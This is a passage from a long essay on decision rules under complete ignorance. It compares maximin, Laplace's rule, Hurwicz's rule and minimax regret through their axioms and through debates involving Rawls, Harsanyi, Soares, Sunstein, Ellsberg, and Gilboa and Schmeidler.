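- Strong domination: she prefers an act that is better in every state.
- Continuity: if she prefers one act to another all along a sequence of problems, she does not have the opposite preference in the limit.
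- Linearity: a change in the zero or the unit of utility leaves the ranking as it was.
- Row adjunction: a new act does not change the ranking of the old ones.
- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every act's utility in one state does not change the ranking.
- Column duplication: listing a state twice does not change the ranking.
- Convexity: if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes an equal mixture of them at least as much as either.
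- Special row adjunction: a new act does not change the ranking of the old ones, provided that in each state some old act is at least as good as the new one.

In the table below, each rule is the only one that satisfies all the axioms marked "defining" in its column. The Hurwicz column describes the whole family of rules, one for each α.

| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
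| Ordering | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Symmetry | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Strong domination | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Continuity | holds | defining | defining | defining |
| Linearity | holds | holds | defining | holds |
| Row adjunction | defining | defining | defining | fails |
| Column linearity | defining | fails | fails | defining |
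| Column duplication | fails | defining | defining | defining |
| Convexity | holds | defining | fails if α < 1 | defining |
| Special row adjunction | holds | holds | holds | defining |

All four rules satisfy six of the axioms, so the dispute is about row adjunction, column linearity, column duplication and convexity.

### Splitting a state in two

Suppose the agent lists the second state twice, once for each way an irrelevant coin might land. The choice is now between (2.5, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Under Laplace's rule the averages are about 0.83 and 1, so she switches to the certain payment, although she has learned nothing and the acts have not changed. Under maximin she compares 0 with 1 in both versions and chooses the certain payment each time.

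Column duplication rules out such reversals. Gustafsson (2022) reports in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that the economist Ken Binmore considers the reversal fatal to Laplace's rule. Binmore asks why a completely ignorant agent should accept that two copies of a state are different states with equal probability. A defender of Laplace can reply that the agent should apply the rule only to a list of states that seem equally likely to her. This is sensible, but an agent who can recognise such a list already has an opinion about probabilities.

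Column duplication also has an awkward consequence. Suppose there are a hundred states, and one act yields 0 in the first and 1 in the rest, while another yields 1 in the first and 0 in the rest. Most people would take the act that yields 1 in 99 states. But by symmetry the agent is indifferent between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and if she lists the second state 99 times, column duplication requires her to be indifferent between the two hundred-state acts as well. The defence is that someone who prefers the first act is treating the length of her list as evidence, so she isn't completely ignorant. This seems right to me as a reading of complete ignorance, though it also suggests that people are rarely completely ignorant.

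### Why no rule satisfies them all

Column linearity concerns amounts that the agent receives whatever she chooses. Suppose someone adds a bonus of 3 in the second state, so that (2.5, 0) becomes (2.5, 3) and (1, 1) becomes (1, 4). Under maximin the agent switches from the certain payment, (1, 1), to (2.5, 3), because the worst result of (2.5, 3) is 2.5 and the worst result of (1, 4) is 1. Column linearity forbids the switch, since her choice has no effect on whether she gets the bonus.

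Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, find little intuitive appeal in column linearity. Following the statistician Herman Chernoff, they use a form of independence instead. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent's choice counts or she gets a payoff that depends only on the state. Independence requires her to choose as she would if her choice were sure to count. A defender of maximin can answer that the outside payoff matters because it changes which state is dangerous. If it makes one state comfortable whatever she does, a cautious agent protects herself against the other. The two sides disagree about whether a cautious agent should focus on how badly off she might be or on how much better she might have done by choosing differently.

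Minimax regret satisfies column linearity, because a bonus that comes with every act leaves all the regrets unchanged, but it violates row adjunction. If the farmer can sow only maize, worth (10, 0) in a wet and a dry season, or sorghum, worth (4, 4), the largest regrets are 4 for maize and 6 for sorghum, so she sows maize. If the merchant also offers millet, worth (0, 9), the largest regrets become 9 for maize, 6 for sorghum and 10 for millet, so she sows sorghum. Adding a crop she doesn't choose has reversed her preference between the other two. This would be reasonable if the merchant stocked millet because he expected a drought, but row adjunction is meant for cases where a new option gives no information about the states.

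Given ordering, symmetry and strong domination, no rule can satisfy row adjunction, column linearity and column duplication together. A short derivation brings out the conflict:

1. By symmetry, the agent is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1).
2. She lists the second state twice. By column duplication, she is indifferent between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1).
3. By symmetry, she is also indifferent between (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Row adjunction lets us put all three acts in one table, and by transitivity she is indifferent between (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0).
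4. These two acts differ only in the second state. By column linearity, an extra unit there is worth nothing to her, whatever she gets elsewhere. By symmetry, the same is true of every state.
5. She is therefore indifferent between (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). But strong domination requires her to prefer (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0).

Any two of the three axioms are compatible with the rest. Laplace's rule violates column duplication, minimax regret violates row adjunction, and maximin and Hurwicz's rule violate column linearity. Convexity distinguishes maximin from the other rules in Hurwicz's family but plays no part in the conflict.

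### How the axioms force the worst case

Puppe and Schlag break Milnor's proof for maximin into three steps. In the first, symmetry and row adjunction imply that the order of the utilities in an act's list does not matter, so the agent is indifferent between (0, 3, 4) and (4, 0, 3).

The next step shows that only an act's best and worst outcomes matter. The agent is indifferent between (0, 4) and (4, 0). If she lists the second state twice, she is indifferent between (0, 4, 4) and (4, 0, 0), and therefore also between (0, 4, 4) and (0, 0, 4). By strong domination and continuity, any act (0, m, 4) with m between 0 and 4 is at least as good as (0, 0, 4) and no better than (0, 4, 4). Since she is indifferent between those two, the value of m makes no difference to her.

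Convexity then makes the best result irrelevant. The agent is indifferent between (0, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 0), so she must like an equal mixture of them, (0, 2, 2), at least as much as either. An act with a worst result of 0 and a best of 2 is therefore at least as good as one with a worst of 0 and a best of 4. Repeating the argument lowers the best result to 1, then 1/2, and so on. By continuity, the limit (0, 0, 0) is also at least as good as (0, 0, 4), so the chance of getting 4 adds nothing to an act whose worst result is 0. In the same way, every act is exactly as good as getting its worst utility for certain, and strong domination ranks guaranteed payments by size.

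Without convexity, the agent could be an optimist. If α is 1/4, the acts (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) each score 3/4 under Hurwicz's rule, but an equal mixture of them, (1/2, 1/2, 0), scores only 3/8. Critics find this odd, because the mixture is just a coin toss between two acts she likes equally. In *Characterizing cautious choice*, Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) interpret convexity as not minding a coin toss between two acts one would choose.

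That argument also supports a conclusion that a maximin agent must reject. If a coin toss between equally good acts cannot make her worse off, because she ends up with one of them anyway, it cannot make her better off either. Yet under maximin she strictly prefers an equal mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10), which has an expected payoff of 5 in either state, to either act alone. To defend convexity without also requiring indifference, she has to say that the mixture is valuable as a hedge. Puppe and Schlag note that some writers call the axiom ambiguity aversion. The theorem therefore assumes some caution, though only in the form of a weak-looking assumption about coin tosses.

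### The case for minimax regret

An agent who finds column linearity and column duplication compelling has to weaken row adjunction. If she weakens it to special row adjunction, the result is minimax regret. Puppe and Schlag give an example where minimax regret does well. A firm with a unit cost of 1 has one customer, who will pay up to 4, and a rival whose price is an unknown whole number from 0 to 4. Every price from 1 to 4 has a worst profit of zero, so maximin permits all of them, including a price of 1, which never earns a profit. Minimax regret selects a price of 3.

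The axioms support regret less firmly than this suggests. Puppe and Schlag also study a mirror image of the rule, called maximin joy, which measures how far each act exceeds the worst available act in each state and maximises the smallest excess. It satisfies the same axioms as minimax regret, except that the new acts it ignores are those that do at least as well as the worst old act in every state. An agent choosing between the two rules has to decide whether to compare her result with the best or the worst she could have done. Regret is the more familiar feeling, but Chernoff doubted that differences in utility measure it, since losing two units from a high level and losing two from a low one may not be equally regrettable.

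### Arrow and Hurwicz, Maskin, and leximin

Pettigrew explains that Hurwicz was mainly interested in the general class of rules that depend only on an act's best and worst results, which includes the rule that carries his name. Hurwicz characterised this class at the end of 1951, and he and Kenneth Arrow later published a cleaner version, which other writers cite as Arrow and Hurwicz (1972). Pettigrew's simplified version needs only four conditions. The agent's preferences are reflexive and transitive, they respect dominance, they do not depend on which state yields which utility, and they do not change when she merges two states if each act yields the same utility in both. It follows that she is indifferent between acts with the same best and worst results, and that she prefers an act whose best and worst results are both higher.

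This leaves many rules open. An agent might compare the worst results and use the best only to break ties, or she might give the worst result more weight as the gap between the two grows. But it excludes every rule that depends on the results in between, without assuming completeness, continuity or convexity. Pettigrew is sympathetic to Hurwicz's approach and wants to use a similar rule to explain how a person could choose her first degrees of belief, before she has any evidence. He now thinks that considering only the best and worst results is too restrictive, which gives him a reason to doubt one of the four conditions.

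Eric Maskin returned to maximin in 1979, characterising the set of acts it permits in each decision problem rather than a ranking of all acts, as Milnor had done. This set is closer to what an agent needs when she has to choose. Mosquera and colleagues match Maskin's conditions with Milnor's almost one for one. Milnor and Maskin both assumed finitely many acts and states, and said that their results could be extended beyond this case. Mosquera and colleagues agree about Milnor's result but not Maskin's, because Maskin assumes that every problem has a permitted act and that no permitted act is worse than another in every state.

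Both assumptions can fail in infinite problems. If the agent can have any utility of the form a/(a + 1), where a is a whole number, there is always a better act and so no maximin choice. Now suppose one act yields 1/n in the nth of infinitely many states, while another yields 0 in all of them. The first is better in every state, but its results get arbitrarily close to 0, so maximin ranks the two equally. Mosquera and colleagues therefore replace domination with a weaker condition, that an act which dominates a permitted act is also permitted. They do not regard losing the stronger condition as a defect, because they distinguish rational choice, which looks for the best act, from cautious choice, which avoids disasters. But someone who wants to show that maximin is rational cannot rely on that distinction so easily.

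Leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties, has its own characterisations, including one that Pattanaik and Peleg published in 1984. Barberà and Jackson compared leximin with maximin in 1988. Leximin violates two of the axioms that characterise maximin, continuity and column duplication. Barberà and Jackson also studied the protective criterion, a relative of leximin that compares which states bring the worst results rather than how many do. Its rankings can therefore stay the same when states are split, but it is not transitive.

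### Gustafsson's defence of Laplace

The derivation above relied on indifference between (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which is already hard to accept because (1, 1, 0) is better in one state and worse in none. Gustafsson uses this conflict to prove that no rule can satisfy symmetry, transitivity, row adjunction and column duplication while also requiring the agent to prefer an act that is better in some state and at least as good in all the others. Pettigrew independently noticed the same conflict. The proof does not assume column linearity, so a defender of maximin cannot avoid the result by rejecting independence.

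Gustafsson concludes that the splitting objection to Laplace's rule would eliminate every plausible rival too. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid sensitivity to splitting only by violating the stronger dominance principle, while leximin satisfies that principle but depends on how the agent divides the states. If she discarded dominated acts before applying maximin, she would prefer (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) but be indifferent between each of them and (0, 1, 1), so her preferences would not be transitive.

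The theorem weakens the case for maximin, but maximin's failure is less serious than that of Laplace's rule. Under Laplace's rule, splitting a state can reverse a strict preference, as it did between (2.5, 0) and (1, 1). Maximin leaves a tie where there should be a preference, and in an actual choice the agent can break the tie in favour of the dominant act. Gustafsson also considers making the division of states less arbitrary by counting two states as different only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably produce an enormous number of states.

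### What complete ignorance assumes

Milnor's result is a representation theorem because an agent satisfies the seven axioms if and only if she ranks acts by their worst utilities. There is no credal set to identify, because the rule always takes the worst case over all distributions.

The derivation depends on symmetry, an axiom that treats all states alike. Suppose the farmer can take a bet that pays if it rains tomorrow or one that pays the same amount if a meteorite hits her field. Symmetry and column duplication require her to be indifferent, and under maximin both bets are worth nothing. The same is true of a bet that no meteorite will hit. Almost nobody is this ignorant, and an agent with some information needs axioms, such as those Gilboa and Schmeidler found in 1989, that allow for a narrower set of distributions.

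The proof also assumes that the same utilities are possible in different states, because it uses symmetry to move utilities from one state to another. Puppe and Schlag consider a firm that faces either a recession or a boom, where every possible profit in a boom is higher than every possible profit in a recession. Suppose one plan yields 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another yields 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second plan. A rule that compares plans only by their worst result in the good states, here the boom, selects the first. That rule also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms, because symmetry no longer connects the two kinds of state.

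Puppe and Schlag repair the theorem for cases where the ranges of utilities overlap. They add Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom that mixing two acts with the same certain outcome does not change which is preferred. This allows all the utilities to be shrunk towards a common point until they fit inside the overlap, and Milnor's proof then works. Where there is no overlap, the axioms do not require the agent to focus on the worst state.

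### Maximin as an extreme attitude to risk

A more recent approach to maximin starts from the theory of risk. In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility for agents who know the probabilities but care more about bad outcomes than expected utility allows. Such an agent takes the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement weighted by R(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and R is a function expressing her attitude to risk. If the two states are equally probable, (2.5, 0) is worth 2.5 × R(1/2). With R(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected utility, 1.25. With R(p) = p², it is 0.625, so she prefers the certain payment of 1.

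Maximin is the extreme case, in which R is 0 for every probability below 1. Buchak noted this but excluded maximin from her theory, which requires R to be continuous and strictly increasing. She argues that someone choosing means to their ends should give some weight to every possible improvement, and maximin gives most improvements none.

In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) keeps that requirement but drops another. He lets R grow without limit as the probability p approaches 1, as −log(1 − p) does. The worst outcome then has infinite weight, and every other outcome has a finite positive weight. An agent with these weights compares worst outcomes first, as under maximin, but she also considers the rest. In the boat company's position, she would use the free and perfect forecast because the possible gain of €3,000 has positive weight. Easwaran's rule violates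 two of Buchak's axioms, fewer than ordinary maximin or leximin does.

The rule avoids the dominated choices that Milnor's axioms permit, but it needs probabilities to do so. The weight on each outcome above the worst depends on that outcome's probability, so an agent in complete ignorance could not calculate the weight. Easwaran's argument therefore supports giving priority to the worst case as an attitude someone may take to known risks, not as a response to ignorance of those risks.

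## The objection that maximin throws away likely gains, from 1971 onwards

An agent who guards against the worst case often gives up gains she would probably have had. Savage made this complaint in 1951, and it became the standard objection to maximin after John Rawls used the rule in a theory of justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He calls this imagined choice the original position.

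### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls argues that people in the original position would choose equal basic liberties for everyone and would allow inequalities of wealth only where these also benefit the worst-off. Someone would pick the same principles if her enemy were going to assign her a place in society, so Rawls describes them as the maximin solution. But he does not assume that there is an enemy, and he denies that maximin is a suitable guide to choice under uncertainty in general. He thinks it plausible under three conditions, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

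- The agent has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares very little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls illustrates the rule with three decisions whose gains, in hundreds of dollars, depend on the circumstances:

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
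| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects the third decision, but so does an agent who gives the three circumstances equal probability, since the decisions' average payoffs are about 4.3, 4.3 and 6.3. The third decision is best for anyone who gives circumstance 1 a probability of at least 0.32, however she divides the rest between the other two, because choosing differently risks a large loss for a small gain.

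Suppose a safe option guarantees a utility of 99, while a risky one yields 100 if things go well and 0 if they go badly. Rawls's second and third conditions both hold. An agent who maximises expected utility would take the safe option unless the probability of the bad outcome was below 1%, so the first condition only has to ensure that she can't be confident the probability is that low. Now let the risky option yield 1,000 if things go well, which breaks the second condition. Maximin still selects the safe option, but that choice maximises expected utility only if the bad outcome has a probability above 90%. Lacking reliable probabilities doesn't give her a reason to assume it is that high.

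So the case for maximin rests mainly on the second and third conditions. Rawls came to a similar view in later writing, where he gave the first condition a relatively minor role. This makes his defence of maximin modest, because when the last two conditions hold strongly, nearly any Bayesian would choose the same option. The defence was enough for Rawls, who only needed to settle one unusual choice, but it gives an agent no reason to follow maximin where a Bayesian would choose differently.

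Rawls himself describes a series of cases with two possible states, in which one option yields 0 or n and the other yields 1/n or 1, respectively. Maximin selects the second option however large n is. When n is 1,000, the agent gives up 999 in one state to gain a thousandth in the other. Rawls concedes that following the rule becomes irrational once n is large enough. He replies that a real economy doesn't offer such trades, because the higher earnings of the better-off presumably cover things like the cost of training, which also helps the worst-off. That reply may defend his principle of justice, but it doesn't defend using maximin to choose crops or jobs.

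### Harsanyi's flight

The economist John Harsanyi had argued since the 1950s that impartial people would maximise expected utility. In his review of Rawls, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his best-known example, someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death, so maximin requires her to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

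Harsanyi's example is very effective against maximin over outcomes, the version of the rule he targets. It also shows that the rule's verdict depends on which outcomes the agent has thought of, which shouldn't be true of a rule for serious decisions. If she adds to her list that a car might kill her on the way to work in New York, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, and maximin permits either.

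Maxmin expected utility gives a different answer if the agent can put a low enough limit on the probability of a crash. Suppose the dull job has a utility of 0, the good job 1 and death −10,000. If the highest probability of a crash in her credal set is one in a million, the lowest expected utility of flying is about 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so she flies. If the highest probability is one in a thousand, the lowest expected utility is about −9, so she stays. Staying would be too cautious for a flight on an ordinary airline, but perhaps not for one in an experimental aircraft.

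The example also falls outside Rawls's conditions, because airlines have accident records and the agent cares a good deal about the better job. Rawls later agreed with Harsanyi that maximin would be irrational as a general rule, but they still disagreed about the original position. Harsanyi wanted each person there to assume an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to the principle of maximising average utility. He noted that one can defend this assumption by the principle of indifference, or as the moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same weight. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the whole disagreement comes from different moral ideals, not from a mistake in decision theory. If so, neither man's account of the original position settles how one person should choose under radical uncertainty.

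### The Game of Drawers

Nate Soares, a researcher who works on decision theory and AI, aimed his objection at maxmin expected utility itself. His 2014 post *Knightian uncertainty* describes a game with two boxes, each of which has a drawer A and a drawer B. The player faces one of the boxes and must open one of its drawers, but she doesn't know which box it is. She does know what the drawers contain:

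| Drawer | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 |
| B | $2 for certain | $10 for certain |

On average, drawer A pays $3 in Box 1 (0.01 × 99,300 − 0.99 × 1,000) and $5 in Box 2. Suppose the player trusts these odds but has no probabilities for the boxes, so her credal set contains every distribution over the two. Box 1 is the worst case for both drawers, and there drawer A is worth $3 and drawer B $2. If her utility is linear in money, maxmin expected utility selects drawer A, and she loses $1,000 99% of the time.

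Soares expects most people to choose drawer B. He concludes that maxmin expected utility is less cautious than it seems, because the agent guards against the worst case under one kind of uncertainty but takes risks under the other as freely as any Bayesian. Maximin over outcomes, which looked absurd in Harsanyi's example, gives the cautious answer here. It selects drawer B because the worst outcome of drawer A is losing $1,000.

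The prospect of losing $1,000 is mostly a result of treating money as utility. If the player has savings of $50,000 and logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, drawer A is about as bad as a certain loss of $450 in either box. Drawer B is then better in both boxes, so maxmin expected utility selects it. She would need about $50 million to prefer drawer A in Box 1. This agrees with Soares's argument elsewhere in the post that caution about money belongs in the utility function. He would take a certain $100 over a gamble on a thousand-sided die that pays $101 on 999 faces and costs him $898 on the last, even though the gamble pays a tenth of a cent more on average. If the same numbers were utilities, he would gamble, because they would already include how much the loss hurt.

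A Bayesian who values money at face value and is sure she faces Box 1 would also open drawer A, so the large loss can't be an objection to maximin in particular.

If the figures are utilities instead of dollars, a smaller problem remains, and this one does concern maximin. Drawer A is worth 3 in Box 1 and 5 in Box 2, and drawer B is worth 2 and 10. A player who follows maxmin expected utility gives up 5 in Box 2 to gain 1 in Box 1. A player who follows minimax regret instead compares these two differences directly. Her largest regret is 5 with drawer A and 1 with drawer B, so she opens drawer B. If she may randomise, she can reduce her largest regret to 5/6 by opening drawer A with probability 1/6. As with the farmer's millet, though, a third drawer that she never opens could reverse her choice between the other two.

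She can also choose drawer B without changing the rule. If she is confident that Box 2 has a probability above 1/6, drawer B has the higher worst-case value. She also prefers drawer B if she thinks the chance of winning in drawer A might be 0.998% instead of 1%, because drawer A's worst-case value then falls to about 1. Soares's example requires her to know nothing about how probable each box is, yet trust the odds inside the boxes to within about a thousandth of a percentage point. That is possible in a casino, but people rarely know some odds so exactly while knowing nothing about others.

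Soares considers the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty arbitrary. He argues that both are facts about the player's mind and that she should treat both as ordinary uncertainty. A defender of maximin can answer that the player has a reason to trust the 1% figure but no reason to trust any figure for the boxes, which is a difference in her evidence and not in the world. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why she should evaluate the drawers by their values in Box 1.

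Soares also claims that such an agent stays pessimistic however strong the contrary evidence is. This seems too strong, because a player who has seen Box 2 in half of a thousand rounds can remove from her set the distributions that make it very rare. The objection is stronger when the agent cannot narrow her set. A tennis match between two badly mismatched players is over, and a maximin agent thinks her probability that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which. If a bookmaker offers her odds of a billion to one on the player of her choice, she refuses, since either bet might be certain to lose. If she can randomise, she can let a fair coin choose the player, which gives a $1 stake an expected profit of about half a billion dollars whoever won. But once the coin has landed, she would want to cancel the bet, because it might be certain to lose.

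Despite his objections, Soares allows that the rule can be a useful heuristic for people, because they are overconfident and gain less from each additional unit of most goods.

### Precaution in regulation

Governments sometimes face decisions that fit Rawls's conditions better than a game with drawers does. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used the conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, which recommends acting against serious threats before their probability is known. He begins with a choice between option A, which leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, B seems sensible. Gardiner proposes that a government should take precautions against the worst outcome when all three of Rawls's conditions hold.

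Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable. He applies the same reasoning to genetically modified crops. He also requires that the threat be realistic, since otherwise a government would have to guard against every imaginable one.

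The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts much of this but thinks regulators can seldom say they care little about the cost of precautions. If they could, the argument would be almost trivial, because nobody disputes that it is worth paying $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. He describes three situations in which maximin becomes hard to defend.

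A precaution may impose high costs or risks of its own. Sunstein thinks that a government following maximin on climate change would make energy much more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty. A precaution may also remove large benefits. Strict regulation of genetically modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap food, and eliminating the worst cases associated with artificial intelligence would forfeit large gains in health, safety and wealth. Finally, a precaution may create new dangers whose probabilities are also unknown. Action and inaction then both have a catastrophic worst case, and maximin selects the option whose worst case is less bad, which may be inaction.

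The costs of precautions also add up across dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards with known probabilities, some as high as 90%. If it pays to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have no money left to address the hazards that are almost certain to occur. A regulator who considers each danger separately will miss this, because each precaution looks affordable on its own.

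Economists have often objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes probabilities, which the agent doesn't have under pure uncertainty. He grants that the objection has some force when she knows a range, such as a 0.02% to 0.05% probability of a terrible outcome. Suppose the outcome would cost $100 billion and the government values money at face value. Under maximin over outcomes, it would pay any sum below $100 billion to prevent the outcome. Maxmin expected utility, which uses the worst distribution in the range, is a fairly mild form of caution when the range is narrow. Here the government would use 0.05% and pay at most $50 million.

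Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually give some range. Even without one, he suggests, they can weigh how much worse one option's worst case is against what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology would bring annual net benefits of $2 billion at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, while a ban would bring neither. Maximin selects the ban. Sunstein would probably allow the technology, since the loss is small and the possible benefit is 200 times as large.

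### Which distributions belong in the set

Sunstein presents this comparison as a rough cost-benefit analysis that needs no probabilities, but it has a simple connection with credal sets. Suppose there are two states and both options do at least as well in the better state as in the worse one. The option that maximin over outcomes rejects falls short by a in the worse state and is ahead by b in the better state. If the better state has probability q, the rejected option has the higher expected utility when bq > a(1 − q), that is, when

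q > a/(a + b).

Since both options are worth least when q is lowest, an agent who follows maxmin expected utility only has to check this condition for the lowest q in her set. The table applies the condition to the examples above, taking utility to equal dollar value for the drawers and the technology.

| Option that maximin over states rejects | Shortfall in the worse state | Advantage in the better state | Probability the better state must exceed |
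|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the good job | 10,000 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Drawer B | 1 | 5 | 16.7% |
| Rawls's first option, with n = 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Allowing the technology | 10 million | 2,000 million | 0.5% |

Taking the flight requires a high probability of a safe landing, but according to accident records the actual chance is well above that threshold. Allowing the technology requires very little evidence in its favour. A regulator who bans it because of maximin must regard a probability of success below 0.5% as a serious possibility, and few regulators could defend that. The more an agent gives up in the better state for a fixed gain in the worse one, the more extreme the distributions in her set have to be. Like the boat company's case, most of the striking cases against maximin therefore depend on sets that include probabilities close to zero for the better state.

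An agent who wants to avoid these cases needs evidence to exclude some distributions. Sunstein points out that when Gardiner dismisses a threat as unrealistic, he is already judging its probability. An agent who excludes nothing also has to admit hypotheses on which every option is catastrophic, which can leave her unable to rank her options. But the player in the Game of Drawers has no evidence about the boxes, so she cannot honestly claim that Box 2 has a probability above 1/6. She has to accept the loss of 5 for the sake of 1, or give up the rule.

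## The Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem of 1989

An agent who can rule out some probability distributions, unlike Milnor's completely ignorant agent, needs a theorem for maxmin expected utility with any credal set. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave one in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that they published in 1989. They wanted to explain a puzzle about bets on coloured balls that Daniel Ellsberg had described in 1961.

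### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, imagines an urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random, and she wins either $100 or nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, the four possible bets are these:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Possible expected utility | Lowest |
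|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg asks the player to choose between "red" and "black", and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". He reports that people very often choose "red" and then "black or yellow".

No probabilities fit both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, a player who maximises expected utility prefers "red" to "black" only if r > b. She prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if b + y > r + y, so b > r. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so that payoff shouldn't affect the choice, yet raising it from 0 to 1 for both bets reverses the preference.

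Maxmin expected utility accounts for both choices. The player's credal set has one distribution for each possible number of black balls. The lowest expected utility of "black" is 0, which occurs if there are no black balls, while "red" always has 1/3. The lowest expected utility of "red or yellow" is 1/3, which occurs if there are no yellow balls, while "black or yellow" always has 2/3. No single prior can account for both choices, because it would have to give black and yellow each a probability below 1/3, and their probabilities must sum to 2/3.

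Ellsberg points out that the older rules don't account for these choices. All four bets have the same best and worst results, so maximin over outcomes and Hurwicz's rule make the player indifferent. Minimax regret fails too, because the regrets are the same in both pairs.

Ellsberg tried such choices on well-known economists and statisticians. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms, while Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey violated them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Some people, including Savage himself, reconsidered their violations and decided to keep them. This suggests that the choices aren't simply careless, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, ran an experiment with similar bets and found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary phenomenon.

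### The axioms and the theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler use Anscombe and Aumann's setting, in which an act assigns a lottery to each state and the agent can mix two acts state by state. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. In the axioms below, f, g and h are acts, and α and β are numbers strictly between 0 and 1.

- Weak order: the ranking is complete and transitive. That is, f ≽ g or g ≽ f, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
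- Certainty independence: mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. For every constant h, f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h.
- Continuity: no act is so good or so bad that even a tiny share of it in a mixture decides the ranking. If f ≻ g and g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g for some α, and g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some β.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. If f(s) ≽ g(s) for every state s, then f ≽ g.
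- Uncertainty aversion: a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. If f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all acts. For some f and g, f ≻ g.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty credal set C such that

f ≽ g exactly when min over p in C of EU_p(f) ≥ min over p in C of EU_p(g).

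The utility of a lottery here is its expected utility, and u is unique except for its zero and unit. C is unique if the sixth axiom also holds. If that axiom fails, the agent is indifferent between all options, and any set can serve as C. There may be infinitely many states, in which case the distributions need only be finitely additive.

The next table compares these axioms with von Neumann and Morgenstern's, as Anscombe and Aumann extended them to acts.

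| Axiom | Expected utility | Maxmin expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and transitivity | required | required |
| Continuity | required | required |
| Monotonicity | required | required |
| Independence | for mixtures with any act | only for mixtures with constant acts |
| Uncertainty aversion | follows from independence | required separately |

Full independence implies uncertainty aversion. If f ~ g, mixing each with g leaves them equally good, and since g mixed with itself is still g, the mixture of f and g is exactly as good as g. So every agent who satisfies the axioms for expected utility also satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, with a set of priors that contains only one distribution. Their theorem shows how an agent may depart from a single prior, but it gives a Bayesian no reason to do so.

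Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it ignores hedging, such as the doctor's coin toss between two treatments. A constant act cannot serve as a hedge, since it gives the same outcome in every state. They add that people can picture mixtures with a constant act more easily than mixtures with an arbitrary one, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

Even certainty independence is a substantial assumption. If a player values a bet on black at a tenth of the prize's utility when that utility is 1, she must also value it at a tenth when the utility is 1,000. Someone who ignores ambiguity when she bets a dollar but worries about it when she bets her house violates the axiom, and she isn't obviously irrational.

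### From preferences to a set of priors

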